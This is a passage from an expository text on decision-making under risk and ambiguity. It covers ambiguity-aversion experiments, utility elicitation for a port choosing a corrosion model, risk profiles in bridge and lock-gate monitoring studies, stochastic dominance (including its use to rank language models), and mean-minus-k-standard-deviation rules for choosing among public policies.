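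Larry Epstein criticised the theory in 2010 with new thought experiments in Ellsberg's style. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the examples pose no paradox for the theory, and that it handles them better than one that judges every option by its worst-case probabilities. The worst-case rule would give no guidance on the drone programs, because each posterior assigns some probability to success rates arbitrarily close to zero.

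The compound-lottery objection is strong for a port choosing a model. The port's posterior already accounts for its uncertainty, and a concave $\phi$ penalises that uncertainty again. If the port dislikes the uncertainty because it will use the model many times, it can express this with an ordinary utility function of the total outcome over all uses.

### Experiments with unknown odds

If ambiguity aversion comes from mishandling compound lotteries, the two should occur in the same people. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries were tightly associated. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of the subjects who did reduce them were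 still not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these came from the more mathematically trained part of the sample. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, tested students and policy makers. Most reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were objective and simple enough, but not when the probabilities were subjective.

Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, in *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), separated the sources of uncertainty with decks of cards. They offered 125 students in Italy €20 if a card drawn from a deck was the colour the student had chosen, and found each bet's certainty equivalent from a list of choices between the bet and sure sums. One deck was half black and half red. Others were drawn from a pile that mixed two kinds of deck, either all-black and all-red decks, or decks that were 25% black and decks that were 75% black. The table shows how much less the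 students valued a bet on each of the other decks than a bet on the half-black deck.

| What the students knew about the pile | All black or all red | 25% or 75% black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal numbers of the two kinds | €0.10 | €1.40 |
| The two kinds in unknown proportions | €1.18 | €1.81 |
| At least half are of the two kinds, and the rest could be anything | €1.71 | €2.10 |

Students valued a bet €2.30 less when the deck's composition was completely unknown. They chose their own colour, so they had no reason to fear that someone had stacked the deck against them. As far as they knew, every bet was a single draw with a 50% chance of winning, so anyone who maximises expected utility would value all the bets equally, whatever their attitude to risk.

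On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected winnings to avoid uncertainty about the proportions, and another 5.3% to avoid the possibility that the deck was of neither kind. The second figure matters for choosing models because a port's list of corrosion curves rarely includes the true one.

Only 20% of the students gave answers that fitted expected utility. Another 49% valued the compound lotteries with known odds differently from the simple one, which suggests that they disliked the two-stage description itself. Aydogan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 84 people at a congress of actuaries, for prizes of €200, though they paid only one participant in ten. Only 17% of these professionals valued the compound lotteries with known odds differently. Another 28% treated only the unknown odds differently, about the same share as among the students (31%), and the remaining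 55% or so gave answers that fitted expected utility. The average premium for avoiding both kinds of unknown odds was no lower, at 13% of expected winnings against 10.5% for the students. It was 11% in an online version with 740 participants, each of whom saw only one type of pile.

Training therefore seems to remove much of people's difficulty with compound lotteries, but a minority still strongly dislike unknown odds. Some of that dislike is hard to defend. Jabarian (2022) reports an experiment in which people avoided ambiguous bets in favour of known ones that were objectively worse. Such pairs are easy to construct. If someone draws a ball from an urn with unknown numbers of red and black balls, puts it back and draws again, the two balls have at least a 50% chance of matching in colour, whatever the mixture. Nobody whose preferences follow the smooth theory would prefer a known 49% chance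 of winning to a bet on a match.

We can also use the students' answers to judge whether ordinary ambiguity aversion could change the port's choice for a single drone flight. The students valued the half-black deck at close to its mean, so their utility for these sums was nearly linear. With the exponential $\phi$, a loss of €1.18 on the deck that was all black or all red then corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.5, and a loss of €1.81 on the 25% or 75% deck corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 3. The port would choose the 100-flight program for a single flight only if $\alpha$ exceeded about 9.5. Someone that averse to ambiguity would value a program that was equally likely to always succeed or always fail at no more than a known 7% chance of success.

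## Utility curves as risk profiles

The port should adopt model A if its coefficient of risk aversion is above 0.213 per million euros, and model B if it is below. Using this result requires knowing the port's coefficient.

### Asking for certainty equivalents

Analysts can measure a person's utility curve by asking which guaranteed sums the person finds exactly as good as given gambles. Suppose the port's director is considering yearly savings between 4 and 12 million euros. The analysts set the utility of 4 million to 0 and of 12 million to 1, then ask three questions.

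1. What certain saving is as good as an even chance of 4 or 12 million? The director says 7 million. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so 7 million has a utility of 0.5.
2. What certain saving is as good as an even chance of 4 or 7 million? The director says 5.3 million, which therefore has a utility of 0.25.
3. What certain saving is as good as an even chance of 7 or 12 million? The director says 9.1 million, which has a utility of 0.75.

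A risk-neutral director would have answered 8 million to the first question. The exponential curve that fits this director's answer of 7 million has a coefficient of 0.131 per million. It predicts 5.35 and 9.10 million for the other two questions, so it describes the director well. The port should therefore adopt model B.

The analysts can check the answers with a fourth question. An even chance of 5.3 or 9.1 million has an expected utility of 0.5, so the director should value it at 7 million. If the director says 8 million, the answers are inconsistent and the analysts should go back over them.

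A small error in the director's answers can change which model the port should adopt. If the director had answered 6.4 million to the first question, the coefficient would have been about 0.225 and the port should have adopted model A.

### What experiments find

The best-known experiment on such curves uses choices instead of prices. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, asked people to choose ten times between a safe option, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, in steps of ten percentage points. A risk-neutral person switches to the risky option after four safe choices, and a person with square-root utility switches after six.

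About two-thirds of the participants took the safe option more than four times, so they were risk-averse even with only a few dollars at stake. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes paying in cash and sometimes only asking people to imagine the prizes.

| Prizes | Average safe choices, imagined | Average safe choices, paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | | 5.2 |
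| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became more cautious when the larger prizes were real but hardly changed when they were imaginary. When the original prizes returned at the end, the average fell back to between 5.3 and 5.5, so practice probably does not explain the added caution. Only 19 people faced the prizes multiplied by 50 and 18 those multiplied by 90. Still, the port director's answers about millions of euros are also about imaginary sums, so they may understate the director's caution.

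The experiment also shows that an exponential curve can predict badly at stakes far from those used to fit it. A coefficient of 0.2 per dollar predicts five safe choices with the original prizes, which is about right. With prizes 20 times as large, it predicts nine, but the participants averaged six. Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible curve, whose coefficient of relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $2 to 1.2 at $180.

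Researchers have since disagreed about that rise. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, pooled 54 replications of the experiment with about 7,000 participants, and their estimates support a constant coefficient of relative risk aversion. They also found a negligible difference between men and women.

*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of estimates, with 812 from 166 papers, based on about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The papers all fitted prospect theory or a special case of it. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people choose, people judge gains and losses separately and reweight the probabilities. The average coefficient of relative risk aversion for gains was 0.33, which gives a utility curve that bends less than a square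 root. For losses, the average person was risk-seeking.

These averages support using even chances in the director's questions. A person with average reweighting treats a 50% chance as 49.5%, but a 10% chance as 18%. If the analysts had asked about a 10% chance of 12 million, the answer would have reflected both the director's view of money and the usual overweighting of small chances.

Imai and colleagues found that the method of measurement predicted the estimates better than any other feature of the studies. People who choose from a list of certain sums show less curvature than people who make separate choices between two options. Asking people for prices is even less reliable. Holt and Laury describe earlier experiments in which people looked risk-seeking when selling a gamble, because they asked a high price, and risk-averse when buying the same gamble, because they offered a low one.

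The way analysts present the outcomes can also affect the choice. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, asked 2,640 people to spend a promotion on one of two customers. In one example, the promotion would raise one customer's chance of buying from 10% to 11% or the other's from 5% to 10%. Half of the participants also saw the probability of selling to neither, one or both. This information changed their choices substantially but did not make them more profitable on average. A director who sees the full distribution of model B's savings might show a different attitude to risk from one who sees only the separate chances of storms, repairs and closures.

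The same person's answers also vary from one occasion to the next. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered 358 measures of risk preference taken from 579,114 people. In tasks where people chose between gambles, only about a quarter of the variation between people was free of random error. For questions about how willing people are to take risks, the figure was 61%. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another.

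Asking the questions in nine sittings would raise the reliable share from 25% to 75% if the errors are independent. If the port doesn't repeat them, it should treat the director's coefficient as a range, perhaps 0.08 to 0.25, and check whether the switching point falls inside it. Here it does, so the port can't yet tell from the interview which model to adopt.

### A lock gate with a hidden gap

Engineers have also written down risk profiles without interviewing anyone. Chadha, Ramancha and colleagues did so in *The modeling of risk perception in the use of structural health monitoring* (2023) for a miter gate at the Greenup lock on the Ohio River. A miter gate is one of the pair of doors that close a river lock. Over the years, the gate loses contact with the concrete wall that supports it. The gap is under water, where nobody can see it, so the engineers estimate its length from 46 strain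 gauges.

The engineers can do nothing, or they can shut the lock, inspect the gate and repair it if necessary. Chadha and colleagues assume that doing nothing costs 0 dollars if there is no gap and 1 million dollars if the gap is 180 inches long, the length at which failure is imminent. Shutting the lock costs 150,000 dollars if there is no gap and 400,000 dollars at 180 inches. Both costs rise linearly with the length of the gap and are equal at 36 inches. Below that length, doing nothing is cheaper.

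They then bend the cost lines to represent attitudes to risk. Write $x$ for the gap as a share of 180 inches. In millions of dollars, doing nothing has a perceived cost of $g(x)$ and shutting the lock one of $0.15+0.25\,g(x)$, where

$$g(x)=\frac{\ln(1+bx)}{\ln(1+b)}.$$

The number $b$ sets the risk profile. Chadha and colleagues call the engineer a risk-averter if $b$ is positive, which makes $g$ concave, and a risk-seeker if $b$ is between −1 and 0, which makes $g$ convex. As $b$ approaches 0, the lines straighten again. Each engineer chooses the action with the lower average perceived cost over the posterior distribution of the gap.

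The two perceived costs are equal when $g(x)=0.2$. An extreme risk-averter, with $b$ of about 1,000, therefore shuts the lock when the gap is known to exceed 0.5 inches. The threshold is 12 inches for a moderate risk-averter, 36 for a risk-neutral engineer, 81 for a moderate risk-seeker and 146 for an extreme one.

Chadha and colleagues simulated strain measurements for five gaps between 10 and 170 inches, calculated a posterior for each and found the choice under every risk profile. All 25 choices were the same as they would have been if the true gap had been known. Chadha and colleagues take this as a sign the method is robust. It also means uncertainty about the gap did not change any choice.

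### Whether the profiles describe risk

A known gap is a simple test of the profiles because it involves no risk. Suppose the engineers know that the gap is 5 inches. Doing nothing costs about 28,000 dollars and shutting the lock about 157,000. The extreme risk-averter still shuts the lock, even though nothing is uncertain.

When there is real risk, Chadha and colleagues' extreme risk-averter is strongly risk-seeking in Arrow and Pratt's sense. The decision-maker maximises the utility curves in the earlier sections, so a concave curve there means risk aversion. Chadha and colleagues minimise a concave cost, which has the opposite effect. On this engineer's curve for doing nothing, a certain loss of 500,000 dollars has a perceived cost of 0.90, while a coin flip between losing nothing and losing a million has a perceived cost of 0.50. The engineer therefore prefers the coin flip, and would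 choose it over any certain loss above about 30,500 dollars.

In these profiles, the value of a sum of money also depends on the action. To the extreme risk-averter, a loss of 200,000 dollars counts as about 770,000 if it comes from doing nothing and about 340,000 if it comes from shutting the lock, whereas a utility function of money would give both losses the same value.

One of the paper's results cannot come from any such function. In the first simulated case, the extreme risk-averter shuts the lock, at an average extra cost of about 106,000 dollars. The posterior for the gap has a mean of 10.5 inches and a standard deviation of 2.7, which puts the 36-inch crossing point more than nine standard deviations above the mean. Doing nothing is therefore cheaper in practically every posterior sample. Anyone who prefers losing less money to losing more gives doing nothing the higher utility in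 those samples, and so on average, whatever the curve.

The extreme risk-seeker makes the opposite mistake. When the posterior has a mean of 98 inches and a standard deviation of 14, shutting the lock is cheaper in nearly every sample, but the risk-seeker does nothing, which costs about $257,000 more on average.

An ordinary risk-averse utility would change the threshold much less. With a standard deviation of 13 inches, as in one of the paper's five posteriors, an engineer with a risk-aversion coefficient of 10 per million dollars would shut the lock at an estimated gap of about 30 inches instead of 36. With a standard deviation of 2.7 inches, the threshold would hardly change.

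### A safety margin

The risk-averse profiles express a sensible wish to act before the estimated costs make it necessary. Chadha and colleagues give several reasons for this. The cost lines are approximate, and engineers who know this may prefer to do a little more than the maintenance guide requires. The monitoring system may underestimate the gap, and the cost of a fatal failure is especially hard to estimate. They also mention that nobody has checked their computer model against a gate with a known gap, so its estimates could be biased.

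To see how large a margin each profile implies, we can find the cost of failure that a risk-neutral engineer would have to assume to use the same threshold. The table keeps the costs of shutting the lock fixed.

| Profile | Shuts the lock above | Cost of failure that would justify this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme risk-averter | 0.5 inches | $51 million |
| Moderate risk-averter | 12 inches | $2.4 million |
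| Risk-neutral | 36 inches | $1.0 million |
| Moderate risk-seeker | 81 inches | $0.58 million |
| Extreme risk-seeker | 146 inches | $0.43 million |

The moderate risk-averter's margin is reasonable for an organisation that thinks failure might cost two or three times the official estimate. The extreme risk-averter's is reasonable only if the estimate is about fifty times too low. If the doubt is put into the cost figure, colleagues can argue about it and correct it when better evidence arrives, which is much harder with a curve labelled "risk-averse". Chadha and colleagues suggest averaging over a range of possible failure costs.

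Real risk aversion could also justify an early repair if the cost of doing nothing depends on chance. Suppose a gap of 10.5 inches gives a 5.8% chance of a failure that costs a million dollars, and otherwise costs nothing. The mean cost is still 58,000 dollars. An owner with exponential utility would pay the 165,000 dollars for a shutdown if their risk-aversion coefficient were above about 2.1 per million dollars. Such an owner would also refuse an even chance of winning 460,000 dollars or losing 230,000. That much risk aversion is plausible for a small company but hard to defend for the Corps, which spends billions on its locks. To make this calculation, the engineers would have to apply the utility curve to failure and survival separately, not to the average cost at each gap.

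### The owner and the manager

Risk attitudes also matter when one person pays for information and another acts on it. Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues study this in *Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (structural health monitoring), using a real footbridge at Princeton University and two fictional people. Ophelia, the owner, decides whether to buy sensors. Malcolm, the manager, decides whether to close the bridge after a truck hits it.

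Closing the bridge for a month's inspection costs $139,800. Leaving it open costs nothing if it is undamaged and $881,600 if it is damaged. Before seeing any data, both people think the probability of damage is 30%. They expect the strain sensor to read near 0 microstrain (millionths of the original length) if the bridge is sound and near 1,000 if it is damaged, with wide errors in both cases.

Ophelia is risk-neutral. Malcolm has an exponential utility function that makes a loss of $881,600 twice as bad for him as for her. Ophelia would close the bridge at readings above 310 microstrain, and Malcolm would close it above 170. At these thresholds, the probability of damage is 16% and 9%, respectively. Malcolm is risk-averse in the usual sense because his utility falls faster than the loss grows, unlike that of the cautious person in the lock study.

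Without sensors, both Ophelia and Malcolm would close the bridge. With sensors, Ophelia can expect to save $55,200 if she decides herself and about $51,300 if Malcolm decides. His caution costs her about $3,900 per accident.

If the prior probability of damage is 10%, Ophelia would leave the bridge open without sensors and Malcolm would close it. The sensors are then worth $103,670 to her if Malcolm decides, almost twice what they would be worth if she decided, because he closes the bridge less often when he has their data.

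The value of information can even be negative. In an example from Bolognani and colleagues, Malcolm is strongly risk-seeking and the probability of damage is 55%. Without sensors, both he and Ophelia would close the bridge. With them, Malcolm would keep it open at readings up to 423 microstrain, while Ophelia would close it above 70. She would pay up to $10,562 to prevent him from using the sensors, though they would be worth about $12,500 to her if she made the decision herself. I. J. Good's result that free evidence never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation holds only when the person who bears the consequences also makes the decision.

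Bolognani and colleagues explain why such differences are common. The owner has many structures, so losing one is a small loss compared with the whole stock, while the manager may be responsible for a single bridge. They argue that no utility function is better than another as long as both obey the axioms. That is a good reason to respect people's choices about their own money, but Malcolm is deciding about Ophelia's, and his curve should not determine how much of it to spend. She could give him a closing threshold of 310 microstrain and keep the $3,900.

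The manager may know something the owner's figures leave out. If Malcolm closes the bridge early out of concern for the people who walk across it, and the $881,600 does not include injuries, then the figure is too low and both of them should use a higher one.

Chadha and colleagues instead propose that an organisation average the perceived costs of all its engineers who make decisions. They compare two invented workforces, one more cautious than the other. At an estimated gap of 45 inches, the cautious workforce shuts the lock and the other does nothing, by a margin of only about 4,000 on the scale of perceived dollars. Averaging needs a common scale because the axioms give no way to compare different people's utilities. The paper creates this scale by assuming that all engineers agree about the costs at 0 and 180 inches. A different assumption could reverse a choice this close. Averaging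 also means that hiring a few bold engineers can change how the organisation treats a gate, even if the gate and its users stay the same.

Copying the way people usually choose can also lead public authorities to make decisions that few taxpayers would want, even if many of them would make similar choices themselves. *Condition-Based Multiobjective Maintenance Decision Making for Highway Bridges Considering Risk Perceptions* uses both utility theory and a version of prospect theory to choose among plans that trade maintenance costs against failure costs. Prospect theory describes ordinary choices well, but repairs and failures are all losses, and Imai and colleagues found that people are usually risk-seeking about losses. On the average curve for losses, an even chance of losing a million dollars is only as bad as a certain loss of about $377,000. An authority that adopted this curve would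 refuse to pay $400,000 for a repair that removed a 50% chance of a million-dollar failure.

### Dislike of risk or diminishing value

Two port directors could both value an even chance of 4 or 12 million euros at 7 million, but for different reasons. One would spend the first millions on urgent repairs and the later ones on less important things. The other finds every million equally useful but dislikes not knowing how many the port will get. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, both have the same utility curve, and people disagree about whether this is a fault.

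Economists have traditionally followed Bernoulli in explaining caution by the diminishing value of money, and Bolognani and colleagues do the same. The best argument for this approach is that both directors will make the same choice between any two models, so an adviser has no reason to treat them differently. If the second director dislikes uncertainty because it causes worry or awkward board meetings, the analysts can include these consequences in the description of the outcomes.

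The best argument against using a single utility curve to represent attitudes to risk comes from cases where value does not seem to diminish. A rescue team can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving two or nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, though they would not say that the second life is worth less than the first. Defenders of the single curve can reply that utility only summarises choices and implies nothing about the worth of a life. But then the caution needs an explanation other than diminishing value.

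An analyst can try to measure diminishing value and dislike of risk separately. Suppose the first director says that going from 4 to 7.5 million would be as great an improvement as going from 7.5 to 12. The midpoint in value is then 7.5 million, half a million below the midpoint in money. The director valued the gamble at 7 million, so half of the 1 million risk premium comes from diminishing value and half from dislike of risk. If the director had put the midpoint in value at 8 million, the whole premium would come from dislike of risk.

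Asking whether one improvement is greater than another has a practical use, although sceptics doubt that the answers mean much because no choice between gambles can reveal them. If the port's first millions are valuable because a loan is due, that part of the curvature should disappear once the port repays the loan, while a dislike of risk would remain. The analysts would then know which part of the old curve they could keep.

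The source of the curvature does not affect the choice between models A and B, as long as the analysts measured the curve with gambles over the same savings. A curve based only on how serious each loss seems would leave out the dislike of risk. Chadha and colleagues describe their curves partly as the importance that different people attach to increasing damage. This may be why the curves change the choice even when the gap is known.

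There are two main ways to represent a dislike of risk that is separate from the value of the outcomes. One is to change the rule for averaging, as Buchak's theory does by reweighting the probabilities. The other is to keep expected utility and let people care about the chances themselves, so that an outcome includes the risk taken to get it. This treats dislike of risk as one desire among others, but it lets almost any pattern of choices fit the theory, as adding regret to the Allais choices does.

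Some of the curvature in experiments may come from neither source. Imai and colleagues describe a model in which people seem risk-averse about small sums because they perceive numbers imprecisely. They also describe an experiment by Ryan Oprea that removed all the risk from a set of gambles but kept them equally complicated. People still misjudged them in much the same way as they misjudge probabilities. A director who has worked through what each saving would mean for the port and corrected any contradictions is therefore likely to give a better curve than one who answers quickly.

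## Choosing without a complete utility function

The interview with the port's director gave a range of 0.08 to 0.25 per million euros for the coefficient of risk aversion, which includes the switching point of 0.213. Several rules can narrow or settle the choice with less information than a utility curve. The least demanding rules assume only that the port prefers a larger saving to a smaller one.

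### First-order and second-order dominance

A model first-order dominates another if, for every amount, it has at least as high a probability of saving more than that amount, and a higher probability for some amounts. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. If utility is 1 for savings above 7 million euros and 0 otherwise, expected utility is the probability of saving more than 7 million. Any increasing utility curve can be built up from steps like this at different amounts. The dominant model does at least as well on every step, so its expected utility is at least as high.

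Model A has a 98% chance of saving more than 7 million and a 2% chance of saving more than 9 million. For model B the chances are 76% and 38%. Neither model therefore first-order dominates the other. The cumulative distributions of two normal variables with different standard deviations always cross, so first-order dominance cannot rank any of the port's models.

One model second-order dominates another when every risk-averse person would find it at least as good. To establish this, it is enough to check utility curves that rise one for one up to some amount and stay flat above it, because every risk-averse person's curve can be built from these. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent definition that is easier to calculate. One model dominates another if the average of its worst outcomes is at least as high, whether "worst"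 means the lowest 1%, the lowest 50% or any other share. When the share is 100%, the averages are the models' means, so a model with a lower mean never dominates.

For normal distributions, one model dominates another at second order if its mean is at least as high and its standard deviation is no larger. The port's model C has a mean saving of 7.8 million and a standard deviation of 3 million. Models A, B and D all have a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation, so the port can drop model C if it is at all risk-averse. The port cannot use this rule to choose among A, B and D, because among those three a higher mean always comes with a larger standard deviation.

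First-order dominance stays the same if the analysts re-express the attribute, for example as a logarithm, but second-order dominance can change. The model known to fail in 1% of uses second-order dominates the one that fails in either 0.1% or 2.2% when the analysts use the failure rate itself. When they use its logarithm, neither model dominates, because the uncertain model has the better mean but might still fail more often. Analysts therefore have to choose the scale before they test for second-order dominance.

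### Checking posterior samples

Both checks need only the lists of savings that the analysts already have. They sort each model's samples from lowest to highest. If the lists are equally long and every value on one is at least as high as the value in the same place on the other, the first model first-order dominates in the samples. For second-order dominance they compare running totals. With the four samples per model used earlier, in millions of euros, the lists are:

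| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A, saving | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Model B, saving | 6.1 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Model A, running total | 7.4 | 15.3 | 23.4 | 32.0 |
| Model B, running total | 6.1 | 14.1 | 23.0 | 33.6 |

Model B has the higher value at three of the four positions in the sorted savings, and model A has the higher value at three of the four running totals. Neither model has first-order or second-order stochastic dominance over the other.

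Sampling error can hide a real dominance. Model A's mean is only 0.2 million above model C's, so with 100 samples from each, the sample means have a 26% chance of coming out in the wrong order. With 1,000 samples the chance is about 2%. To see how far they can trust the result, analysts can resample the lists with replacement many times and count how often it holds.

The first-order check also helps catch badly built utility functions. In the lock-gate study, one risk profile led the engineer to shut the lock although doing nothing was cheaper in practically every posterior sample. Comparing the two sorted lists of costs would have revealed this.

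### When neither model dominates

Exact dominance is a strict test. Suppose one model saves 7 million for certain, and another has a 99% chance of saving 20 million and a 1% chance of saving 6.99 million. Almost anyone would choose the second, but it does not dominate the first because its worst outcome is slightly lower.

Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed a relaxed test in 2002 that ignores small violations. Nitsure and colleagues use a version that measures the violation as a share. For first-order dominance of $X$ over $Y$ it is

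$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(q_Y(t)-q_X(t)\big)_+^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(q_Y(t)-q_X(t)\big)^2\,dt},$$

where $q(t)$ is the value below which a share $t$ of the outcomes lies, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The ratio is 0 if $X$ dominates and 1 if $Y$ does. For second-order dominance, running totals of the quantiles take the place of $q$. The user sets a tolerance, and a ratio below it counts as dominance.

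The port's models show why the tolerance must be chosen carefully. The violation ratio is 0.30 for first-order dominance of model B over model A, but only 0.07 for second-order dominance of A over B, because A has the better average for every share of worst outcomes up to 85%. Nitsure and colleagues try tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, and A would almost second-order dominate B under any of them. Yet any port with a risk-aversion coefficient below 0.213, including a risk-neutral one, should choose B. The director's best estimate was 0.131, so choosing A by the relaxed test would go against the director's preferences.

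*Rank-size analysis of optimal portfolio weights with a reverse-engineering application* (2026) applies a related test to formulas that describe the sizes of an investor's holdings. Each formula has 732 fitting errors, and the paper compares the formulas by their average over the worst error, the worst two, and so on up to all 732. One formula counts as better than an exponential one once the tolerance reaches 0.0167, while the exponential counts as better only once it reaches 0.6915. The method works best when the gap is this large, because the choice of tolerance is then unimportant.

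Another approach is to narrow the group of decision-makers who have to agree. Hardaker and Lien's check of certainty equivalents does this by setting an upper limit on risk aversion. If the port were sure that its risk-aversion coefficient was below 0.2, it could choose model B without knowing anything more.

### Ranking language models by dominance

Nitsure and colleagues used dominance to compare language models on two risks, failing to follow instructions and producing toxic text. To assess instruction following, they scored 12 models' answers to 5,000 prompts with eight automatic measures of how closely an answer matched a reference. They replaced each score with the share of all the models' answers that it beat, then took the geometric mean of the eight shares. With two equally weighted measures, an answer that beat 90% of the others on one and 40% on the other would score √(0.9 × 0.4)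 = 0.6.

They then calculated the violation ratio for every pair of models and ranked each model by its average ratio against the other eleven. This avoids setting a tolerance, but a model's position can depend on which other models are on the list. To test whether the differences were statistically significant, they resampled the scores 1,000 times and lowered the significance level to correct for comparing 66 pairs.

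Open Assistant came first of the 12 models under every method. Flan-T5 came fifth or sixth by win rate, which is how often a model's answers beat the others', but last by second-order dominance. A win rate ignores margins, so a model can win many comparisons narrowly and fail badly in the rest. The dominance ranking was also closer than the win-rate ranking to one based on ChatGPT's scores of the answers. This is only weak support for dominance, because Nitsure and colleagues also used second-order dominance to order the ChatGPT scores. The comparison also doesn't show where a plain average would have ranked Flan-T5.

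A toxicity comparison covered five models and six measures, with about 200,000 completions from each model. First-order and second-order dominance mostly agreed. Over all the prompts, when only the completions were scored, MosaicML's MPT 30B did best and Llama 2 70B did worst.

These distributions describe outcome chance, which is how scores vary from answer to answer. Ranking by second-order dominance therefore suits someone who cares about each answer and doesn't think an excellent one makes up for a terrible one. Someone who will use a million answers and cares only about their total score should look at the mean and how precisely the test measured it.

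### Mean minus k standard deviations

A common shortcut is to score each model by its posterior mean minus a multiple $k$ of its standard deviation,

$$\mu-k\sigma,$$

and adopt the highest. The port would be indifferent between models A and B when $8.0-0.5k=8.4-2k$, which gives $k=0.267$. With $k=1$, model A scores 7.5 million and model B 6.4 million.

The exponential-utility formula instead subtracts half the coefficient of risk aversion times the variance. Because $k$ has no units, its switching value is the same whether the port counts one year's savings or twenty. That is convenient, but it also means the size of the stakes has no effect. If the savings were 8.0 and 8.4 thousand euros instead of millions, a port with $k=1$ would still choose model A, although hardly any organisation that size would pay to avoid so small a risk. New data also change the two penalties at different rates.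 If inspections halve both standard deviations, the switching value of $k$ doubles, while that of the coefficient of risk aversion quadruples.

The strongest objection is that the rule can reject an option that never pays less than the alternative and sometimes pays more. For example, a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10 has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. With $k=2$ it scores −5, so the rule ranks it below a certain 0.

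Skewed posteriors can cause the same mistake in practice. Suppose model E is like model A, except that it has a 10% chance of saving a further 10 million. Its mean is 9.0 million and its standard deviation is 3.04 million. For any $k$ above 0.39 the rule prefers model A, because the chance of a large gain raises E's standard deviation, which the rule penalises. The mistake cannot happen between two normal distributions, because one can first-order dominate the other only if their standard deviations are equal, and the rule then prefers the one with the higher mean.

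Nitsure and colleagues list measures of risk that avoid the problem. One is the average shortfall below the mean, which is 2.5 for the gamble on 0 or 10. Subtracting it from the mean of 5 leaves 2.5, so the rule prefers the gamble to a certain 0. The weight on the shortfall must not exceed 1. With a weight of 2, a 40% chance of 10 would score 4 − 2 × 2.4 = −0.8, and the rule would again reject a dominating option. On one toxicity measure, ranking by mean minus standard deviation put Llama 2 7B ahead of MPT 30B, while second-order dominance put MPT 30B first.

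### Choosing k to guarantee a result

*Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to public policy. A government estimates the benefit of each policy, with a standard error, and chooses the policy whose estimate minus $k$ standard errors is highest. The paper plots each policy with its standard error on the horizontal axis and its estimated benefit on the vertical axis. The efficient frontier consists of the policies for which no other policy has both a higher estimated benefit and a smaller standard error. The rule selects the point where a line of slope $k$, lowered from above, first touches the frontier.

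They choose $k$ so that the government can report a level of benefit that its policy will reach with, say, 95% probability. For one policy fixed in advance, the estimate minus 1.64 standard errors is such a level. But the estimate for the policy that comes out on top is often too high by chance, which is the optimizer's curse. They therefore make $k$ large enough for the lower limits on all the policies to hold at once with 95% probability, so that the limit on the chosen policy holds too. If the errors are normal and independent, $k$ is 1.95 for two options, 2.57 for ten and 3.28 for a hundred.

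If the port treated its two posteriors as estimates of this kind, it would score model A at 7.02 million and model B at 4.49 million, adopt model A, and report a saving of at least 7.02 million. A port that trusts its prior does not need the larger $k$, because its posteriors already account for the selection. It could report model A's fifth percentile, 7.18 million.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also limit the regret, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of the truly best one. For normal errors, with probability at least $1-2\beta$,

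$$\text{regret}\;\le\; s_{\text{best}}\,(q_0+k)+s_{\max}\,\max(q-k,\,0).$$

Here $s_{\text{best}}$ is the standard error of the truly best policy (the smallest one if several tie), and $s_{\max}$ is the largest standard error of any policy. With probability $1-\beta$, all the estimates are within $q$ standard errors of their true values at once, and $q_0$ is the same multiple for the best policies alone. Once $k$ reaches $q$, the second term disappears, so an imprecise estimate of a bad policy no longer weakens the guarantee.

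For the port, with $\beta=0.05$, $q_0$ is 1.64 and $q$ is 1.95. If model A is truly better, the limit is 4.7 million with $k=0$ and 1.8 million with $k=1.95$. If model B is truly better, the limit is 7.2 million with either value of $k$. The limit guards against bad luck and is not a forecast. Under the port's posteriors, the average regret is 0.64 million from choosing model B and 1.04 million from choosing model A, so a risk-neutral port still does better with B.

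### Fourteen social programmes

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the rule on 14 US programmes evaluated in randomised trials. They measured each programme by its benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. Separately for two age groups, they split a budget among the programmes using a 95% guarantee, and compared the result with spending it all on the programme with the highest estimate.

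| | Highest estimate | 95% guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Over 25: allocation** | All to Holistic Wrap-around Services | 96.9% Medicaid for single adults in Oregon, 2.7% adult job training, 0.4% Holistic Wrap-around Services |
| Estimated benefit per dollar | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Guaranteed benefit per dollar | −2.14 | 1.04 |
| **25 and under: allocation** | All to Head Start | 51.4% Head Start, 48.6% Wisconsin Scholars Grant |
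| Estimated benefit per dollar | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| Guaranteed benefit per dollar | 0.48 | 0.76 |

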